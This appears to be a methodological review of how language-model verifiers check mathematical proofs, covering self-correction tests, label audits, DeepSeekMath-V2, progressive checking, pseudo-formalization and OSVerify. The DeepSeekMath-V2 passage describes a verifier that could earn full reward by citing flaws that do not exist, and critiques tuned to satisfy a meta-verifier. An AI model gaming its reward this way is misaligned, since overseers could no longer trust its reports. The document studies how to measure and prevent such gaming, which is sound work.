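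Small changes in wording can have large effects on self-correction. In *Self-Correction Bench* (2025), 14 models had an average failure rate of 64.5% when correcting errors in their own output. Appending "Wait" cut these failures by 89.3%. Zhang gave 11 models five different instructions for revising the same first answers to BoolQ questions. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral instruction lowered it the least, and those that pushed harder for a change spoiled more answers than they corrected. The self-check prompt of Guo and colleagues also encourages disagreement, so the effect of its wording on verdicts should be tested.

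As a control, the tester should run the re-check prompt without any earlier verdict or review, leaving out only the sentences that refer to them. The tester should then split the solutions by whether the first verdict was right and compare the two prompts within each group. Comparing overall accuracy isn't enough, because the solutions that a verifier misjudges at first tend to be harder.

Suppose the first verdict was wrong on 100 solutions and right on another 100. The re-check corrects 30 of the wrong verdicts and makes 10 of the right ones wrong, while the control, which doesn't include the earlier review, gets 35 of the first group right and 20 of the second group wrong. Seeing the earlier review therefore kept ten more verdicts right but led to five fewer corrections. If the two prompts gave the same numbers, the earlier review would have made no difference, and a user could replace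 the rounds with independent readings run in parallel.

### Fair comparisons and enough solutions

The comparison should give each method the same number of tokens, including prompt tokens, which Guo and colleagues didn't match. Voting would then get extra independent readings, and the tester should combine the readings with a tunable threshold as well as a majority rule.

A stopping rule also needs to be compared with the first verdicts and with the verdicts after the final round. Zhang shows why with a program that controls when a model revises its answers. The program raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.4% to 43.6%, but revising every answer gave 43.0%. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, the program did seem to help. Accuracy was 80.8% without revision, 72.3% with every answer revised, and 86.0% with the program. Zhang treats these results as exploratory.

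The most direct test is to measure how often settled verdicts are correct and what share of solutions reach one. A large majority in the first vote already suggests that a verdict is correct, so the tester should compare settled and unsettled verdicts that started with the same majority. Otherwise, stability may seem to predict correctness only because it reflects the size of that first majority.

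Small test sets leave r especially uncertain, because it depends only on the solutions that the verifier first got wrong. If the verifier's first verdicts are right on 80% of 200 solutions, an r of 30% comes from 40 solutions and has a 95% interval of roughly 16% to 44%. An s of 10% comes from the other 160 and has an interval of roughly 5% to 15%. Across these intervals, r / (r + s) could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%, so the tester couldn't tell whether re-checking would help this verifier. With step labels on *Hard2Verify*, an estimate of how often GPT-5 repairs its false rejections would rest on only six solutions.

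Running five verifiers on six solutions doesn't give 30 independent results, because verdicts on the same solution tend to agree. Solutions to the same problem may also be similar. To calculate intervals that account for this, the tester can repeatedly draw whole problems at random with replacement, recalculate the detection and acceptance rates each time, and report the range for each rate. The tester can then give the balanced F1 as a summary.

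Comparing two methods on the same solutions makes better use of a small set, since only the solutions on which they disagree count as evidence for either method. In Reitich's test, 83 programs broke only when Llama 3.2 was given the additional material, and 11 broke only when it wasn't. If the material had made no difference, those 94 cases should have split about evenly.

The prompt, threshold and number of rounds should be chosen on one group of problems, and the reported rates measured on another. All solutions to a problem should stay in the same group, so that settings fitted to particular problems don't distort the reported rates.

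### Auditing the labels

A verifier that finds an error the graders missed will be scored as wrong, and this matters more as verifiers improve. In their work on the any-flag rule, Huang and colleagues reviewed 20 proofs from IMO-GradingBench that had received full marks but that GPT-5 had rejected. GPT-5 had found a critical error in nine of them and a minor error in another nine, and only two of its objections were nonsense. Of ten such objections from Gemini 3 Pro, eight identified critical errors and two were nonsense.

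Corrections of this size can change a result. Suppose a verifier accepts 80 of 100 proofs that the graders passed, and the 20 rejections divide as GPT-5's did. Its acceptance rate is 80% by the original labels. Counting the nine proofs with critical errors as faulty raises the rate to 88% (80 of 91), and also counting the nine with minor errors raises it to 98% (80 of 82). Before they see any verdicts, the graders therefore need to decide how serious an error must be for a proof to count as faulty.

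Wrong labels also distort the two rates. If a verifier first approves a flawed proof that was labeled correct and then finds the error, the change counts as spoiling a correct verdict, although it fixed a wrong one. If the verifier objects in every round, its verdict counts as a stable mistake. Persistent objections to proofs with full marks are therefore a good place to look for bad labels.

Reviewing only those objections would favour the verifier, because corrections could only raise its score. The audit should also cover solutions that the graders marked as faulty but the verifier keeps approving, and a random sample on which they agree, since both may have missed the same error. The reviewers shouldn't know which method or round produced an objection, and they shouldn't have designed the method. Once the labels change, the tester has to rescore every method, including the single pass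 and the vote.

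## Checking long proofs and research mathematics

A research proof can run to dozens of pages, and often nobody knows beforehand whether its main claim is true. Without a final answer or reference solution to compare against, a verifier has to judge the argument from the text alone.

Older test sets are a poor guide to this task. Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) found in *OPV* that most of the models they tested had an F1 score above 90 on *ProcessBench* (using ordinary F1, calculated from precision and recall) when they only had to detect whether a solution contained an error. The solutions in *ProcessBench* came from models that didn't reason at length and tended to make elementary mistakes, and every problem has a checkable answer.

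Small error rates per step add up over a long proof. A verifier that wrongly objects to 0.5% of correct steps will pass about 95% of correct ten-step solutions, but only 37% of correct 200-step proofs. Written mathematics also leaves out routine steps, so the verifier has to decide whether a missing step is routine or hides a real problem.

Valid proofs of hard statements are also rare. If only one attempt in 100 is valid, and a verifier accepts 90% of valid proofs and rejects 95% of invalid ones, an expert would still have to read more than six accepted proofs, on average, to find each valid one.

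### Accepting a proof only after repeated clean checks

*Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes a system in which a single model writes, checks and repairs olympiad proofs:

1. The model writes a solution.
2. It reviews the solution and improves it.
3. With a separate verifier prompt, it goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report.
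4. Optionally, it reviews each item in the report and deletes mistaken objections.
5. It revises the solution in light of the report and returns to step 3.

The pipeline accepts a solution only after it passes the verifier five times. It ends the attempt if the verifier keeps finding critical errors or major gaps.

Step 2 helps partly because it gives the model more computation. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 reasoning tokens per request, and it nearly always used them up on the first attempt. A second request let it continue.

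The verifier prompt distinguishes critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be true but the reasoning is incomplete. After a critical error, the verifier skips everything that depends on it but still checks independent parts, such as the other cases of a case analysis. After a gap, it assumes the step's conclusion is true and keeps checking. The report therefore covers more than the first error, which helps with repairs. If the model disagrees with an objection, the pipeline encourages it to reword the passage, as an author might after a referee misreads a paper.

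With Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 or GPT-5, the pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). In earlier tests by MathArena, a project that evaluates models on new competitions, the same models scored between 21.4% and 38.1% when each picked the best of its own 32 attempts. MathArena also ran the pipeline with Gemini 2.5 Pro on a university contest, where it scored 94.5%, compared with 57.7% for the model alone. These gains come from the whole loop of writing, checking and revising, so they don't measure the verifier's accuracy.

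DeepSeek trained a model for the same kind of loop. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, first had experts score machine-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a verifier to write a critique and a score, with a reward of

1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|

Under this reward, the verifier can receive the full reward on a flawed proof by giving the right score but citing a flaw that doesn't exist. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the flaws in a critique exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating.

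Training the verifier to earn high ratings from the meta-verifier raised the average quality rating of its critiques from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. The higher ratings may not mean that the critiques improved, because they came from the same meta-verifier the verifier had been trained to satisfy.

The two kinds of check can also label new proofs without human graders. The verifier writes several critiques of a proof, and a majority of meta-checks confirms or dismisses each critique that reports a flaw. If enough of the critiques with the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw is confirmed, it gets a 1. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

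For the hardest problems, the final model starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 critiques of each, or 4,096 in total before the first revision. It then takes the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight critiques, preferably ones that report flaws. For each pairing of a proof with a critique, it writes a revised proof. It stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds.

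Human experts graded the highest-scoring proofs and found that the model had fully solved five of six problems from the 2025 IMO, four of six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, and 11 of 12 from the 2024 Putnam competition. The proofs of the solved problems had passed all 64 checks, and the model typically identified the real flaws in the others. This supports the stopping rule, but only four of the 24 problems lacked a full solution, so few cases tested whether the rule would accept a flawed proof.

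Sixty-four clean checks are much stronger evidence than five. After five independent clean checks, p, the probability that one check rejects a given proof, could still be as high as 45% (a 95% upper limit). After 64, the limit is below 5%. But repeating the check, however many times, won't reveal an error that the verifier can't detect.

The stricter rule also rejects many correct proofs, because false alarms add up as they do under the any-flag rule. If each check had a 5% chance of a false alarm, only 4% of correct proofs would pass all 64. DeepSeek's system can use such a rule because it rewrites proofs between rounds, which may remove wording that causes false alarms. But rewriting may also hide an error without correcting it, since the loop ends once the verifier finds no fault in the proof.

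Neither system uses successive self-checking as Guo and colleagues define it. Each new check starts without an earlier verdict, and the text under review changes from round to round. The review of the bug report and the meta-verifier do build on an earlier check, but they re-examine only its objections, not its approvals.

### Halving the proof after each clean pass

Reading whole proofs thousands of times takes a lot of compute, and many of the readings repeat the same work. In their study of the any-flag rule, Huang and colleagues also tested a method that uses less compute, progressive pessimistic verification. The verifier first reads the whole proof. If it finds no error, a program splits the proof in half and has the verifier check each half separately, then each quarter, and so on. The method rejects the proof at the first objection, at any level.

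With n levels, a proof gets at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(n−1) = 2^n − 1 checks, which is seven for three levels. A minimum length keeps the pieces from becoming too small. A proof with an obvious error needs only one check, so most of the checking goes into proofs that look sound.

On all 1,000 proofs in IMO-GradingBench, three levels of checking raised GPT-5 mini's balanced F1 from 76.8 to 83.3. Its acceptance rate fell from 91.7% to 85.0%, while its detection rate rose from about 66% (inferred from the published scores) to 81.6%. The drop in acceptance may partly reflect correct rejections, since some proofs with full marks in this test set are flawed.

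On the 300-proof subset, this version scored 84.9, slightly below the 87 that GPT-5 mini reached with 12 readings of the whole proof. Halving is therefore useful mainly because it costs less. It used at most seven checks, and the researchers' cost curves show that progressive checking performed better at equal cost.

The researchers also used each method inside a solving loop with Gemini 3 Pro on the six IMO problems from 2025, and graded the results by hand:

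| Method | Points out of 42 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 13 | 129,000 |
| 12 checks of the whole proof | 17 | 1,310,000 |
| Progressive checking, four levels | 22 | 985,000 |

One problem accounts for four of the five points separating the two checking methods, and on another problem both methods scored two points below the unchecked attempt. One run on six problems can't establish which method is better. On a second, harder set of contest problems, the loop sometimes made a correct solution wrong, but accuracy was clearly higher at the end than at the start.

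### Rewriting the proof as self-contained blocks

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) divide a proof by its logical structure, whereas a program that simply halves the proof may cut through a lemma.

They take the idea from formal proof languages such as Lean, in which a program can check every step. Each lemma in such a language lists its assumptions, so a checker can judge it without the rest of the proof. The researchers note that translating research mathematics into such a language can take experts months or years. That effort is falling, though. According to Nature's *Anthropic AI ‘formalizes’ proof of Fermat’s last theorem in just 11 days* (2026), Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the theorem with 13 million lines. But Fermat's last theorem already had an established proof, and new research may use concepts that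 no formal library contains yet.

Pseudo-formalization keeps the structure of a formal proof but writes it in ordinary language. Each block has premises, a conclusion and a proof of that conclusion. One diagram records which blocks use the results of which others, and it may not contain a circle, because a circle would mean that the proof assumes what it sets out to prove. A second diagram records which blocks share assumptions, such as "let S be a vector space". The procedure has four steps:

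1. A language model rewrites the proof as blocks. It can then compare the new version with the original and repair any differences.
2. The model checks each block separately. It takes the results that the block cites as correct, but checks that the block meets their conditions.
3. A further prompt, the calibrator, collects the objections and decides which are serious enough to count.
4. The program repeats the first three steps k times and applies the any-flag rule.

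An olympiad solution shows how this can help. An early proposition states that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma wrongly assumes it follows that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the proposition but has members of both signs. In a long proof, the two statements may be pages apart. The rewritten version put the proposition next to the lemma, and the verifier caught the mistake.

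Language models tend to do worse as their input grows, so the researchers want short blocks. They prove that if every block is short and depends on few others, the text needed for each check doesn't grow with the length of the proof. This result doesn't establish whether a model can turn a real paper into such blocks. Rewriting the paper can also silently repair an error or introduce a new one, so the first step includes a comparison with the original.

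To test the method on research papers, they searched for ones whose authors had later announced a correction. One author reported a miscalculation in a lemma but said the main results were unchanged. Another reported a false step in a lemma and no longer knew whether the main result was true. The final set has 100 papers with 109 known errors.

With GPT-5.4 mini, block checking found more of these errors than whole-paper checking and raised fewer objections that matched no known error. But after eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors and raised several unmatched objections per paper. Some of those objections could point to real errors that the authors never announced, so the test can't measure the false-alarm rate.

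A smaller test avoids this problem by using referee reports from the First Proof project, in which mathematicians reviewed AI-written proofs of research problems. The researchers kept the 16 proofs on which the referees agreed, which contained 24 errors. In a single run with GPT-5.5, block checking found 66% of the errors and whole-proof checking found 54%, a difference of about three errors, at almost the same precision (77% and 76%). More runs raised the rate for block checking to 71% but hardly changed the rate for whole-proof checking, which suggests that repeated whole-proof checks kept missing the same errors. Leaving out the proofs on which referees disagreed probably made the test easier than ordinary refereeing.

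Wu and colleagues summarize a model's long reasoning instead of rewriting it in full, dropping abandoned attempts and repeated calculations, and then check the remaining steps in order. This makes sense when a model has written thousands of words of trial and error, but a finished proof has less to cut, and the summary might leave out the flawed step.

### Proposing an error, then validating it

Extra checks raise false alarms, which have to be separated from real errors. In OSVerify, the propose-then-validate method from Nie and colleagues, a validator does this. Like DeepSeek's meta-verifier, the validator judges objections, but it considers them one at a time.

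The model that proposes errors divides the solution at boundaries it chooses, usually into parts as small as a quarter of the whole. It is given the full solution even when it is checking one part. For each proposed error, it must quote the passage and explain why the step fails and how the failure damages the result. The validator then votes 16 times on each one.

A solution from *Hard2Verify* shows why validating an error can be easier than finding it. The problem concerns a rectangle divided into smaller rectangles, no three of which share a corner. The solution wrongly claims that every cut must then run all the way across, and the original annotators accepted this. A counterexample is a square with one rectangle filling its top half and two small squares side by side below. The vertical cut between the small squares stops at the centre, where only those two have a corner. A reader of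 the full solution has to think of doubting the claim, but once someone does, a small sketch is enough to disprove it.

In the section on debate, gpt-oss-120b scored 0.68 when judging whole solutions from the research-level set FirstProof-Eval and 0.90 when judging proposed errors. These are AUROC values (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-rejection rate as the threshold moves. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad item gets a higher rejection score than a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting as half. The model therefore ranked about 68 of 100 such pairs correctly for whole solutions and about 90 for proposed errors.

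The 0.90 covers only errors that the model had managed to propose, so missed errors don't lower it. Far-fetched objections could also raise the figure, because they are easy to dismiss. The detection rates for whole solutions are therefore more useful to someone who wants to filter proofs. With at most 5% false rejections, they were:

| Verifier and test set | Vote over 16 checks | OSVerify | OSVerify, trained validator |
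|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, Putnam100 | 38.4% | 70.4% | 89.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Hard2Verify | 69.2% | 84.7% | 83.2% |
| gpt-oss-120b, FirstProof-Eval | 35.9% | 58.0% | 62.3% |
| GPT-5 mini, Putnam100 | 58.1% | 82.9% | – |
| GPT-5 mini, Hard2Verify | 82.9% | 85.7% | – |
| GPT-5 mini, FirstProof-Eval | 42.6% | 60.0% | – |

On FirstProof-Eval, an expert who relied on the vote with gpt-oss-120b would have had to read about 38 of the 59 faulty solutions, compared with about 25 with OSVerify. The set has only 35 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allows at most one false rejection, and a different sample could move the threshold considerably.

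The researchers chose these thresholds using the test solutions themselves, as they did for the vote. In a more realistic test, they set the threshold using 100 other correct Putnam solutions. The vote couldn't reject any solutions at a 5% target, while OSVerify caught 45 of the 58 faulty solutions and wrongly rejected two of the 50 valid ones. This result is better evidence for OSVerify than the table is.

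Extra computation doesn't explain OSVerify's lead either. At about 128,000 tokens per solution on Putnam100, OSVerify caught 86.2% of the faulty solutions and the vote caught 41.4%, again with at most 5% false rejections. On FirstProof-Eval, OSVerify led at every budget tested. However, the researchers used the test set to choose the best settings for each budget, which probably favoured OSVerify because it has more settings to adjust.

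Training the validator helped most on Putnam100. It was trained on 903 examples of objections that shouldn't count, and 774 of them concerned valid solutions to other Putnam problems. The validator may therefore have learned how much detail official Putnam solutions leave out. The gain was only about four points on FirstProof-Eval, where the style is different.

On *Hard2Verify*, training did not help, because the validator had already confirmed nearly every serious error that the first component proposed. In the remaining faulty solutions (about 15%), that component had found nothing serious to validate. Block checking by pseudo-formalization, a different way of searching for errors, helped more. It caught 89.6% of the faulty solutions within the 5% limit, and adding the validator raised this to 94.4%. With no false rejections allowed, block checking alone had no usable threshold, while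 the combination caught 92.6%.

### Errors found in research papers

Nie and colleagues also used OSVerify on current research, with stronger commercial models in place of gpt-oss-120b. They reviewed 11 preprints from OpenAI, each claiming to solve a central problem in some area of mathematics. In every one, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake that OpenAI's internal models had missed, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. After revisions, the main conclusions of all 11 papers still held.

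These 11 cases are successes for an author who wants a correct text, but if an expert looking for valid results had used a filter that rejected all 11 papers, it would have discarded results that turned out to be repairable. The researchers also report that OSVerify found mistakes in papers submitted to or published in leading journals, and that the authors revised the papers.

Another case concerns the Manin constant, a number that compares two natural ways of measuring on an elliptic curve. For more than 50 years, mathematicians conjectured that it is always 1 or −1 for a class of these curves called optimal curves. *On the Manin Constant* (2026) claims to prove this for every optimal curve over the rational numbers. OSVerify contributed to a manuscript by Chi, Nie and Liu on the same conjecture. It found a mistake in an earlier version that human readers and 12 rounds of AI review by Claude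 Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro had missed.

All 12 reviews could have missed the mistake by chance rather than because of a blind spot. If each review had an independent 10% chance of catching it, all 12 would miss it 28% of the time, and a thirteenth might have found it. The researchers also chose to report this case because OSVerify succeeded. A fair comparison would include mistakes that ordinary reviews caught and OSVerify missed.

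OSVerify also served as the verifier for a system that solves research problems. Together they produced proofs of three open statements in relative Langlands duality, a theory that connects different areas of number theory and geometry. OSVerify passed the final proofs and experts later confirmed them, so it can accept correct research proofs. Learning how many faulty attempts it stopped, and whether it also rejected valid ones, would require a record of the rejected attempts.

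All of these accounts come from the method's developers. One developer, Shurui Liu, is also an author of the Manin manuscript and of a paper containing one of the Langlands proofs. The expert confirmations make it credible that the errors were real and the proofs correct. But the accounts don't provide a detection rate, because nobody knows how many errors remain in the papers, or a false-rejection rate, because they leave out the objections that experts dismissed.

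A broader survey would choose its papers in advance and count every objection. *To Err Is Human* (2025) comes closer to this for AI papers. It used an LLM checker to search for objective mistakes in several years of publications from two major conferences and a journal. The checker proposed correct fixes for 75.8% of the mistakes it identified. Even a count this large leaves out the mistakes the checker missed, unless experts read a random sample of the papers in full.
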